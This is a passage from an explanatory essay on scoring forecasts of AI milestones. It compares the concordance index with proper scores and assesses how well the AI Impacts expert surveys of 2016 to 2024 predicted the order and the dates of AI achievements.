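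The concordance index can also mislead when forecasters state the chance of each milestone by a fixed year, because it measures the order of events rather than whether each one happens by the deadline. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, show that a wrong model can get a higher concordance index than the true probabilities. In their constructed example, everyone has the same risk by the chosen time, so the true risks score 50%. A misspecified model scores 61.9% because it picks up differences in when events happen.

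The same thing could easily happen with AI milestones. Suppose X and Y each have a 60% chance of happening within five years, independently of each other. Within that period, X can happen only in year 1 and Y only in year 5. A forecaster who correctly gives both a 60% chance scores 0.5 for the tie. A forecaster who gives X 70% and Y 50% gets the order right whenever X happens in year 1, which is 71% of the cases where at least one of them happens within the five years. The index therefore gives the second forecaster a higher score, even though both of that forecaster's probabilities are wrong.

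Blanche and colleagues recommend the AUC at the chosen deadline instead, which would give no advantage in this case. But their proof applies to patients drawn independently from a population, and Byrne's counterexample has four linked events. AI milestones are also few and linked, so the AUC isn't safe for rewarding forecasts of them either. A grader who wants honest probabilities should score them with the Brier score.

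### A competition that scored ranks properly

Forecasters in finance have already given probabilities for ranks on a large scale. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that ran for twelve four-week rounds from March 2022. For each of 50 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, teams gave the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth among the 100 assets, the next fifth and so on up to the highest. If every asset lost the same percentage, the ranks would not change, so teams could ignore movements that affected the whole market equally, much as a forecast of the order of events can ignore changes in pace that affect all the events equally.

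The organisers used the *ranked probability score*. Let $F_j$ be the stated probability that an asset finishes in the $j$th fifth or lower, and let $Q_j$ be 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(Q_j - F_j)^2$$

This score is the average of the Brier scores at the cut-offs between ranks, so it is proper, and it penalises a near miss less than a bad one. If an asset finishes in the lowest fifth, a team that was certain of the next fifth up scores 0.2, and one that was certain of the highest fifth scores 0.8. A team that gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth would average 0.16, while one that picked a fifth at random and claimed certainty would average 0.32.

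Only 38 of the 163 teams that competed from the start beat 0.16. The best score was 0.1565, according to *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024), a paper on the method that came eighth. That is only about 2% better. The paper also found that stocks and funds differ in how often they land in each fifth, and that using those frequencies as forecasts generally beat the benchmark. A forecaster could therefore gain a small advantage by knowing only whether an asset is a stock or a fund.

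A forecaster could give each of 32 AI milestones a probability of being among the first six to arrive, and the grader could score these probabilities as soon as six had arrived. The M6 teams had the advantage that all their ranks were settled after four weeks, while the last fifth of a list of AI milestones could remain unsettled for decades.

M6 also had a combined prize, based on the average of each team's rank for forecasting and its rank for investment decisions. The two ranks were barely related (one explained about a tenth of the variation in the other), and only 11 teams beat both benchmarks. A combined rank doesn't show whether a team did much better at one task than the other, and it also depends on which other teams enter.

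### Scoring order and dates together

A better combined score for AI timelines adds two proper scores. The date part can be the CRPS on log waits, cut off at the grading day, and the order part can be the Brier score on order probabilities. Suppose X and Y arrive after 10 and 14 years, twice the forecast medians of 5 and 7. The third forecaster in the table gave both milestones a median of 12 years, with the same log spread of 0.8, and had no view on which would come first.

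| Forecaster | Date part | Order part | Sum | Sum with order at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians 5 and 7, independent | 0.413 | 0.144 | 0.557 | 0.485 |
| Medians 5 and 7, shared pace | 0.413 | 0.029 | 0.442 | 0.427 |
| Median 12 for both | 0.201 | 0.250 | 0.451 | 0.326 |

The order part of the score separates the first two forecasters, whose dates were equally bad. The sum of the two parts narrowly favours the one who believed in a shared pace, but halving the weight on order puts the third forecaster well ahead. Both totals are proper scores. The grader should fix the weights before results come in and publish the two parts separately. Pic and colleagues likewise recommend looking at several scores, since no single one captures everything.

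The larger burden is on the forecasters, who would need to give 496 order probabilities for 32 milestones, all consistent with one another. Someone who gives A a 90% chance of preceding B, and B an 80% chance of preceding C, must give A at least a 70% chance of preceding C. Calculating the probabilities from a simulation guarantees consistency, but most survey respondents won't build one. To score order in an old survey, a grader would have to guess how strongly the respondents thought the dates were linked, and that guess could determine the result. A simpler survey would ask for the order probabilities of only ten or twenty pairs, chosen in advance and mostly from different fields.

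## Which correct orderings show foresight

A forecaster can get a high concordance index while knowing very little about AI. Some pairs of milestones can arrive in only one order, and others are so far apart that almost any informed person would order them correctly. To test for foresight, a grader needs to find the pairs that could have happened in either order.

### Forced pairs

A *forced pair* is two milestones whose order follows from their definitions, usually because one is a weaker version of the other. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* quotes a scale from Richard Ngo, in which a *t*-AGI is a system that outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts get time *t* for each task. A system that beats experts given a month would also beat experts given a minute, so predicting that one-minute AGI will come before one-month AGI shows no foresight.

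The main sequence in *AI 2027* has the same structure. Superintelligence means being better than the best humans at every cognitive task, including coding, so full automation of coding can't come after it, though a forecast of the gap between them can still be wrong. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Eli Lifland's median was the early 2030s, with a gap of about two years.

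The table shows how much forced pairs can raise the index for a forecaster who knows only the definitions of six milestones and picks at random from the orders that the definitions allow. The figures are calculated on the assumption that each of those orders is equally likely to happen.

| Six milestones | Forced pairs (of 15) | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated tasks | 0 | 0.50 |
| Three tasks, each at two levels | 3 | 0.69 |
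| Two tasks, each at three levels | 6 | 0.80 |
| One task at six levels | 15 | 1.00 |

In the second row, getting the three forced pairs and half of the other 12 right would give only 0.60. The average is higher because the definitions also make one order more likely in some of the other pairs. For any two of the tasks, the easy level of one comes before the hard level of the other in five of the six allowed orders. Leaving forced pairs out of the index is not enough, because the other 12 still average 0.61. A better correction is to run the shuffling test using only the orders that the definitions allow.

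### Pairs decades apart and near-ties

Few of the pairs among the 2016 survey's 32 tasks are forced, but many are easy. In the June 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander judged which of the tasks AI had reached and in what year. His first table lists 11 as reached. Based on his judgments, the median answers of the respondents who gave years have a concordance index of 0.63.

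Four tasks had medians of 20 years or more: deciphering a newly discovered language from a single parallel document, writing a best-seller, matching the best Putnam entrants and proving publishable theorems. Alexander marked all four as unreached, so each forms a correctly ordered pair with each of the 11 reached tasks. Without those 44 pairs, the index falls to 0.56. If the organisers had added ten more equally remote tasks, it would have risen to 0.74, even though the respondents would have known no more about AI.

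A pair is easy if informed people agreed on its order when the forecast was made. A grader should sort the pairs into easy and hard on that basis before looking at the results, because otherwise any pair that went wrong will seem to have been hard. A long predicted gap between two events doesn't guarantee that they will happen in the predicted order. The respondents put laundry folding at 5.5 years and publishable theorems at 50, but AI has since progressed in mathematics much faster than they expected.

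Near-ties have the opposite problem. In the combined medians that Grace and colleagues published for 2016, at least half of the tasks fall between 8 and 12 years, about three months apart on average. The method of combining answers can move a task past many others. For example, one task was to beat the best Go players after playing no more practice games than they have. Among respondents who supplied years, its median was 8.5 years, earlier than the 15 tasks with medians of exactly 10 years. Its combined median was 17.6 years, later than all 15.

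The actual dates can be just as close. Alexander dates arrivals only by year, so 18 of the 55 pairs among the 11 reached tasks are tied. Finer dates would not separate all of them, because ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the tasks. A difference of a month may depend on a company's release schedule. It seems best to choose a minimum gap in advance, such as six months or a year, and leave out pairs with arrivals closer together.

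### An impossible order in the 2016 survey

Forced pairs can still show that a forecast contradicts itself. The 2016 survey's median date for machines that can do every task was 2061, but its median date for the full automation of occupations, which are made of tasks, was 2138.

The two questions define nearly equivalent milestones, and the organisers assigned them at random, so two groups with settled views should have given similar dates. Instead, the dates were 77 years apart, a gap that could have reflected a considered belief about the delay between the milestones if they had been very different. Some of the raw answers are even further apart. According to AI Impacts, respondents who supplied probabilities gave a median 10% chance of the all-tasks milestone within 20 years, and 0.01% for all occupations. The wording seems to have influenced the dates at least as much as any belief about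 AI did.

Alexander compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve. Alexander thinks people without a clear opinion make one up on the spot, so small changes in wording matter a lot. Many of the respondents to the AI survey worked on things like computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about the question in these terms.

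The main reply is that respondents read the two questions differently. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, goes through the possible explanations:

- Only the all-tasks question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. The essay doubts that most people read the wording closely enough for this to matter.
- Respondents may have been thinking about when companies will *adopt* the technology for occupations, despite instructions to consider only feasibility. They would then have to expect people to keep jobs for more than 50 years after machines could do them better and more cheaply.
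- "Task" may suggest something narrow or purely mental, while an occupation includes physical work and vague responsibilities.
- Respondents may have generalised from the examples they had just seen. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take longer to replace surgeons and AI researchers than to do any of the listed tasks.

The essay favours an explanation based on what people imagine a task to be, which seems the most plausible of the explanations. If it is right, the respondents did not contradict themselves, but a grader would not know which event the 2061 date refers to and so could not score the pair. The essay suggests asking some people both questions, and checking whether respondents who saw harder example tasks gave later dates for all tasks.

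The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared again in 2022 (2060 against 2164) and 2023 (2047 against 2116). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also found it in the raw 2023 answers, with medians of 20 and 70 years among people who supplied years. Many respondents' fitted curves gave a probability near zero for full automation of occupations by 2100, and many others gave one near 100%, so the median of 2116 describes the views of few people. Adamczewski merges the two questions into one forecast with a median of 2073, which is a reasonable summary of the answers but hides the contradiction between them.

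All this casts more doubt on the dates than on the order of events within one set of questions. Even if asking about occupations makes people add decades to every answer, they can still correctly rank truck drivers ahead of surgeons.

### Disputed verdicts

The index also depends on who decides what has happened. Alexander's first table gives 2021 as the year AI could reconstruct a scene from a video well enough to film it from a new angle, and 2022 as the year it could transcribe speech as well as a typical person. The second and third tables mark both tasks as unreached. The text accompanying the second table counts nine reached tasks, not 11, so this is not just a misprint. The article doesn't explain the difference.

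Some other verdicts are debatable. The Python question asked for code from a system "given only" a specification of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models have seen a great deal of sorting code in training, so the verdict depends on whether "given" includes training data. The table shows how a few changes affect the index for the same 2016 forecasts.

| Verdicts | Tasks reached | Index |
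|---|---|---|
| Alexander's first table | 11 | 0.63 |
| Without video and transcription (his second table) | 9 | 0.69 |
| Also without Python | 8 | 0.74 |
| First table, plus all Atari games in 2020 | 12 | 0.60 |
| First table, plus Angry Birds in 2020 | 12 | 0.69 |

Removing video, transcription and Python raises the index because the respondents gave each a median of 10 years, later than their medians for eight tasks that AI had still not reached. Angry Birds lowers the index until AI reaches it, because the respondents put it second, at 4 years.

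The last two rows depend on whether the grader uses the date a task became feasible, as in the survey question, or the date AI achieved it. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) considered Agent57, an AI that beat a human baseline on 57 Atari games. The question covered all Atari games, of which there are hundreds, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible. Alexander, who was looking for an achievement, marked it as unreached three years later. Angry Birds might also have been feasible by 2020 if a leading lab had tried, though that date is only a guess. Grading by feasibility fits the question better, but it relies on guesses about what labs could have done instead of a public record of what they did.

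Labs may also have results they haven't published. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post that graded the same tasks as of February 2023, did not count GPT-4 because the model was not yet public, though its abilities already seemed fully developed. The post differed from Alexander's first table only in marking the history essay as unreached, which would lower the index slightly, to 0.62. Its author was 90% confident that the true number of reached tasks was between 7 and 15. Requiring public results makes verdicts easier to check, but it can reverse the order of close pairs if labs publish some kinds of result faster than others.

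A verdict on a task at the end of the predicted order can matter more than any of these. The 2016 respondents put publishable theorems last of all 32 tasks, and Cotra's verdict on a similar task in *Hurtling through 2026* was a close call. If a grader counts that task as reached, it forms a wrong pair with every task still unreached. Where verdicts are in doubt, the grader should publish the index under each reasonable set of verdicts.

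### Baselines for a ranking

The weakest test of foresight is whether an ordering beats chance, an index of 0.5. Random shuffles of the 2016 median answers among the tasks match or beat the real index about 8% of the time on Alexander's first table and about 3% on the second (using a normal approximation). Only the second result meets the usual 5% standard, so whether the respondents did better than chance by that standard depends on two disputed verdicts.

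A harder test is to compare a forecast with a ranking of tasks by how difficult they are for people, which takes no knowledge of AI to produce. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report expected waits of 17 years for wiring a new home, 22 for proving publishable theorems and 27 for solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Anyone could produce that order by asking how many people can do each job, so it would have earned the respondents no extra credit even if it had been right.

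The 2016 tasks allow a rough comparison. Five measure AI against an ordinary person, such as a typical listener, a novice player or an unskilled translator. Six require matching or beating the world's best at poker, StarCraft, Go, Angry Birds, running and the Putnam contest. The baseline places the first group earlier than the second and treats the tasks within each group as tied.

| Forecast | Index if AI has reached transcription | Index if it has not |
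|---|---|---|
| 2016 median answers | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty for people | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The respondents outscore the baseline in both columns, but only because they correctly put poker first. If transcription counts as reached, nine comparable pairs don't include poker. All nine include transcription, and the baseline leads on them by 7 points to 2. Two reached tasks are far too few to show that the respondents' knowledge gave them an advantage over the baseline.

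For benchmarks, the obvious baseline is to assume that the order of current scores will not change. The AI Digest's survey covered four benchmarks scored as percentages. At the start of 2025, SWE-bench Verified had the highest score, followed by Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath, and the median forecasts for the end of the year kept that order. By then, Cybench had overtaken SWE-bench, but the order was otherwise the same. The forecasts and the starting scores each put five of the six pairs in the right order, an index of 0.83, so the forecasts were no better than the baseline. Four benchmarks give little evidence of how the forecasters would do on a longer list.

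A benchmark's current score shows how far scores still have to rise, but not how fast they are rising. Cybench started the year almost 37 points behind SWE-bench and finished it a point ahead. This was the only pair on which a forecaster could have beaten the baseline, and the median forecast predicted the wrong order.

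## Did the experts' ordering hold up when their dates failed?

The dates from the 2016 survey held up fairly well for the first seven years, and the order was a little better than chance. The dates from the 2022 survey failed within months. Since then, AI has completed two mathematics tasks that the 2016 respondents had put at the very end of the list, and the 2016 order now looks hardly better than chance.

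### Scoring the 2016 forecasts in 2023

Levermore (2023), writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks as of February 2023. He used only the answers from people who supplied years, because the first deadline in the other version of the question was 2026. The survey was about 6.5 years old, but a task counts as feasible up to a year before a lab completes it, so he compared public results with what respondents had expected within 5.5 years.

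He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, and he estimated that the respondents had expected about nine.

| Chance respondents gave | Tasks | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

To calculate a Brier score, Levermore needed a probability for each task at 5.5 years, but the survey gave only the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being achieved. He used the highest of these probabilities whose year had passed. Transcribing speech had a 10% chance by year 5 and a 50% chance by year 10, so he counted it as 10%. The first version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gave a score of 0.19, and the corrected version gives 0.21.

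He then changed the forecasts and scored them again. He multiplied or divided all the waits by 1.5 to test whether the respondents had the pace right, and shuffled the dates among the tasks to test the order. Shuffling changes only which task gets which date, so the forecast still contains the same 32 sets of dates and still implies about nine arrivals. If the score gets worse after a shuffle, the respondents' ordering of the tasks contained useful information.

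The table shows Levermore's scores beside scores recalculated from his published table. The recalculation interpolates linearly between the stated points instead of rounding down, and so gives transcription a 14% chance.

| Forecast | Levermore's score | With straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |
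| Dates shuffled among tasks | 0.31 (one shuffle) | 0.27 (average of all shuffles) |
| The same 28% chance for every task | | 0.22 |

Changing the pace affects the score less with straight lines. Much of the published penalty for longer waits comes from rounding, which cuts the chance for five tasks that AI had done from 10% to zero. The respondents' pace still scores best of the three, but the margin is too small to rule out a moderate error in pace.

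The 0.31 for shuffled dates came from a single random shuffle, and another shuffle could have given a noticeably different score. The figure is also the same in both versions of the post, so Levermore may not have recalculated it after the correction. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27 by his rounding method too. Knowing which task was which therefore improved the score by about 0.06, rather than the 0.10 suggested by the single shuffle. About 5% of shuffles do at least as well as the real forecast with his rounding, and about 9% with straight lines.

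Levermore concluded that readers should update slightly towards the experts being accurate about which areas of AI would progress fastest. The update should indeed be slight, because a forecaster like Cal, who gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored about the same as the experts. Compared with that flat forecast, the experts' squared error was 0.51 lower on poker, which they had at 90%, and 0.56 higher on Angry Birds, which they had at 80% on a straight-line estimate. Their ordering contained some information, but they were too confident in it for it to improve their score.

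### Early and late misses

Alexander compared each median date with the year in which AI first did the task. By his count, six of the 2016 milestones came earlier than predicted and six later, so the respondents showed no consistent bias. His table has seven or eight late ones, depending on whether half a year counts as late, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best Angry Birds players, though they had been 90% sure it would have by then.

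A balance of early and late misses leaves open whether the misses were large enough to upset the order. Alexander did not calculate that for 2016, so the figures here are this reference's own calculation from his table. With 11 tasks reached and 21 not, there are 268 comparable pairs, of which 134 are concordant, 69 discordant and 65 tied:

$$C = \frac{134 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 65}{268} = 0.62$$

(This is slightly below the 0.63 given earlier for the same verdicts, because Alexander's table dates StarCraft to 2020, while a five-year median points to 2021.)

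Much of this comes from poker. The respondents expected it to come first and it did, so all 31 of its pairs are concordant. Without poker, the index is 0.57.

Five tasks account for 40 of the 69 discordant pairs: Angry Birds, StarCraft, Go with limited practice, Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and laundry folding. The respondents expected AI to master all five fairly soon, with laundry folding at 5.5 years, but Alexander marked them all as unreached. Levermore likewise thought that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The respondents' main error in the order was to expect game-playing abilities before the abilities of language models.

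### The dates that failed in 2022

The second survey finished about three months before ChatGPT's release. Alexander found that nine of its milestones came earlier than the median date and none came on time or late. Eight of the nine came so early that the respondents had given each less than a 10% chance of arriving by then.

Part of this is odd rather than wrong, because the organisers kept the old list of tasks, including some that Alexander judged AI had already done. An AI called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that if AI could already do a task, the question meant something harder.

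That excuse does not apply to the five tasks that ChatGPT was the first to do. No AI had done them when the survey closed, and the correct forecast was about three months. The median forecasts were five, four, five, 10 and nine years.

Changing the pace by a single factor would not have fixed the forecasts. Dividing every wait forecast in 2022 by 20 would have brought those five tasks close to their true dates, but it would also have put all the other tasks within nine months. Alexander marked 23 of the 32 tasks as still unreached in mid-2023.

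The respondents also predicted the order poorly. Alexander reports a correlation of around 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method, between the order in which they expected AI to do the tasks and the actual order. They again expected Angry Birds first.

For the six reached tasks that were still open at the time of the survey, the concordance index is 0.57. That is 0.13 on the same scale as a correlation, which is within Alexander's range. The index for all nine reached tasks is higher, at 0.66, but three of them (poker, grouping unfamiliar objects and writing Python) had happened before the survey, so putting them early in the list took no foresight.

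The 2016 answers do slightly better on the same six tasks, with an index of 0.62. With so few arrivals, the difference could easily be luck, but there is no sign that six more years of watching the field helped researchers predict what would come next.

### Why the dates moved and the order did not

Alexander thinks most respondents had no detailed model of AI progress, so they sorted the tasks by how hard they sounded and gave each group a number of years that seemed reasonable: about three for the easy tasks, five to 10 for the medium ones and around 50 for the hard ones. The medium estimate happened to be about right in 2016. Other researchers did much the same in 2022, but by then the medium-sounding tasks were months away or already done, so their dates were terrible.

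Alexander compares this to Platt's Law, a joke that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. If respondents had followed such a rule exactly, every date would have moved six years later between the surveys. The date for the median task moved three years later, which he describes as halfway between following the rule and keeping the original dates.

The average hides three quite different groups.

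| Median date in 2016 | Tasks | Median move by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 13 | 5 years later |
| 2026 | 15 | 1 year later |
| After 2026 | 4 | 19 years earlier |

The first row looks like Platt's Law, but several of these tasks were overdue by 2022, and anyone who thought AI still could not do them had to give a later date. The second row doesn't fit the law very well. The tasks that were 10 years away in 2016 were mostly five years away in 2022, so their predicted dates had moved by only about a year. The predicted dates for the four hardest tasks became much earlier, moving from 2066 to 2037 for publishable theorems and from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam contest.

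The idea of a few fixed distances seems about half right, because respondents did use very few distinct answers, but the distances shrank. In 2022, 16 of the 32 tasks had a median date of exactly 2027, which leaves the 120 pairs among those tasks with no order.

There is better evidence that the experts sorted tasks by apparent difficulty. In 277 pairs of tasks, the two tasks had different dates in both surveys, and 238 of those pairs (86%) were in the same order both times. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so the agreement is not due to people remembering their earlier answers. Machine learning researchers seem to share a stable view of which tasks are harder.

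The actual order of events matched that view much less closely. Of the 203 comparable pairs for which the 2016 respondents predicted an order, 134 (66%) came in that order. Agreement between surveys, or between experts within one survey, is therefore not good evidence that the order is reliable, since it may only show that the experts all find the same things difficult.

### The mathematics tasks arrive

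Levermore warned that accuracy on the near tasks might be weak evidence of accuracy on the distant ones. The two most distant tasks of 2016 now provide a test of this.

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, where the best human score was 90. The 2016 respondents had expected this to take 35 years, until 2051, but it took a little over nine.

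For publishable theorems, the respondents' median was 2066. The Washington Post (2026) reported that in mid-May 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. This new result on a well-known problem fits Alexander's wording of the task, which is to prove new theorems as difficult as those in top journals. Levermore labels the same task "Prove and generate top theorems", so a strict grader could require an AI that also chooses what to prove, and Erdős posed this conjecture. Under Alexander's looser wording, the task took 10 years instead of the predicted 50.

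Both tasks were achieved well before their forecast dates. They made the experts' ordering less accurate because they came before many tasks that had been forecast to come sooner. Being early would not have affected the order by itself. The next table adds both tasks to Alexander's verdicts, using the dates from the 2016 survey.

| Verdicts | Comparable pairs | Index | Index without poker |
|---|---|---|---|
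| Alexander's, mid-2023 | 268 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| With either mathematics task added | 288 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| With both added | 307 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Both, plus six language, image and music tasks in 2024 | 385 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Both, plus Angry Birds, laundry and the 5-kilometre race before the Putnam | 355 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

With both mathematics tasks added and poker left out, the experts' order is no better than chance. Each mathematics task forms a discordant pair with each of the 19 tasks still marked as unreached, so the two tasks add 38 errors.

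Alexander's verdicts date from 2023, and AI has probably done some of those 19 tasks since, so the last two rows use more generous verdicts. Each task that AI did before the mathematics tasks turns two errors into correct pairs, but it also creates new pairs with the tasks that remain. The fourth row gives the index if AI learned in 2024 to translate fluently, handle bank customers by phone, recognise an object from one labelled picture, read aloud like a human, and write both a hit song and a convincing Taylor Swift song. The fifth gives it if AI became the best at Angry Birds, folded laundry like an expert and outran the fastest humans before the Putnam result. These dates are assumptions, not findings. The generous verdicts bring the index back to just under 0.6, still below its 2023 value.

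The three tasks in the last row matter more than most because the respondents expected two of them so soon. The median forecast was four years for Angry Birds and 50 years for publishable theorems. For theorems to come first, progress on them had to be more than 12.5 times as fast, relative to the forecast, as progress on Angry Birds. That happened if no AI could beat the best Angry Birds players by May 2026. Random error in the dates can't reasonably explain a reversal that large, so the respondents must have misunderstood something about which abilities are hard for AI.

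The 2022 respondents got more credit for the mathematics because they moved the Putnam contest from second-to-last into the large group of tasks forecast for 2027. The table compares the two surveys on the tasks that were still open in mid-2022, using Alexander's stricter verdicts on video and transcription.

| Tasks reached since mid-2022 | 2016 answers | 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six, by mid-2023 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
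| Those six, the Putnam and publishable theorems | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The newer survey is now slightly ahead, but only because the older one has fallen further. Neither beats chance on this set of tasks.

### The survey of December 2024

The fourth round of the survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business publication, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

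The combined median date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, five years earlier than in the 2023 round, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The gap between the two had narrowed from 77 years in 2016 to 56 years.

According to Todd, the same respondents expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Respondents in the 2023 round expected this to take 27 years, until about 2050. So between the two rounds, the date for solving the mathematics problem moved later, while the date for machines that can do everything moved earlier.

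That puts general superiority over humans 12 years before the mathematics, a gap that is hard to defend. The definitions do allow this order, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved.

The predicted order may already have failed. In a mid-September blog post, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) takes it as given that AI has solved Millennium problems, and Todd also writes that AI seems to have solved one that month. If so, AI solved a Millennium problem before it could do every task better than people, which it still cannot do.

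Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls a different order from the surveys. He writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that an AI takeover could not come without warning, and that the warnings would include AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major mathematics problems. That informal forecast puts the mathematics well before machines that outclass people at everything. He wrote this after the fact, so it deserves much less weight than a recorded survey answer. Still, people reasoning about what would have to come first may have ordered these two events better than people asked for a separate date for each.

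The 2024 respondents may also have been the wrong people to ask. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used for the sample. Those researchers would have been the first to see what unreleased models could do in mathematics.

A panel asked in 2025 was more open to an early solution than the respondents to the 2024 survey, but it was deeply divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The median date in the 2024 survey was 2054, so even the panel's doubters were not far from the typical survey respondent.

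### Older technology forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded forecasts separately on whether the predicted event happened and on when it happened. It found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true at all, while forecasts from quantitative methods had the most accurate dates. The dates were too late about as often as they were too early, much as in Alexander's grading of the 2016 survey.

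Their study also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. More recent evidence suggests the opposite for AI. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequency both on the AI questions and overall, but by a smaller margin on AI (0.88, against 1.25 for all questions). The AI questions may have been harder.

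Parenté, Anderson and colleagues (1984) had earlier made the same distinction between whether an event happens and when, in experiments on the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Neither study tested order. Both graded each forecast separately, so a forecaster who expected two technologies in the wrong order would lose marks only for the dates. Being right about whether events happen doesn't show that a forecaster knows their order either. Machines may eventually do all 32 tasks in the AI surveys, and if they do, a forecaster who said so would be right about every task without knowing which comes next.

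## Should a right order earn credit when the dates are wrong?

Ann expected every milestone to take twice as long as it did, but she put all five in the right order. Whether she deserves credit for that depends mostly on what people used her forecast for. It would work very well for people who can wait for each milestone before preparing for the next, but people who have to start preparing years ahead need more accurate dates.

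### The argument for credit

The argument for credit has two premises. The first is that order and pace rest on separate beliefs. A forecaster infers the order from which abilities she thinks are harder and which depend on others, while the dates also require a guess about investment, chips and the number of researchers. The second is that an error in pace shows up early and is easy to correct. If A arrives in half the time Ann predicted, her readers can halve her predicted waits for the remaining events. If both premises hold, Ann has told her readers a lot about events still to come, and a grader who looks only at her dates will miss that information.

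The first premise is reasonable for milestones in one field that depend on the same inputs. It is much weaker across fields, where the order is itself a claim about relative pace. Anyone who predicts that AI will fold laundry before it proves publishable theorems expects the remaining work in robotics to take less time than the remaining work in mathematics. If mathematics then moves much faster than expected and robotics doesn't, the pace error and the order error are the same mistake.

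Some beliefs about pace apply to only one benchmark. Epoch AI reports that some people in the AI Digest survey expected a large gain on SWE-bench because companies tune their models to do well on it. The median forecast was too high for SWE-bench and too low for Cybench, so a different view of the overall speed of AI would not have corrected both errors.

The second premise requires a stable multiplier, but the multiplier for *AI 2027* moved from about 65% to between 70% and 90% in six months. Forecasts may also become less accurate over longer periods. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) divided the 2019 predictions into 105 statements and had 34 volunteers judge them. The volunteers rated more than half as strongly wrong. The 2009 predictions had done considerably better, with an earlier assessment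 finding about as many right as wrong.

Some people replied that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019, so he had the facts right and the timeline wrong. This could be corrected by assuming either that everything comes ten years late or that everything takes twice as long. Under both corrections, predictions for 2009 would come true in 2019. Predictions for 2019 would come true in 2029 under the first and in 2039 under the second. A commenter on the assessment gave the first correction a 15% chance and the second 25%, which leaves 60% for neither.

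Waiting longer will also tend to improve the score whether or not either correction is right. As the assessment points out, many of the predictions stay true once they become true, so a later check should find more of them correct. If every invention on a list eventually arrives, a long enough delay gives the forecaster a perfect score. A grader who picks the delay afterwards can therefore make almost any forecast score well. The correction is a real test only if the grader applies it to the whole list, including the predictions that came true on time, which doubling the wait would make far too late.

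### The argument that the date is part of the claim

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, counts a predicted event that arrives after its deadline as a miss. Each edition makes up to about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and a year later the authors grade each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. They write that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Of the 69 predictions they have graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses, which gives a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

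The authors say that the misses were about timing more than direction, and they give several examples:

- In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked it as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of export controls.
- In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked that as a miss too, adding "let's give it another year", and events have since overtaken it.
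- In 2021 they predicted that ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, would reach a market value of $500 billion. A year later it was worth about $165 billion, and it took years longer to get close.

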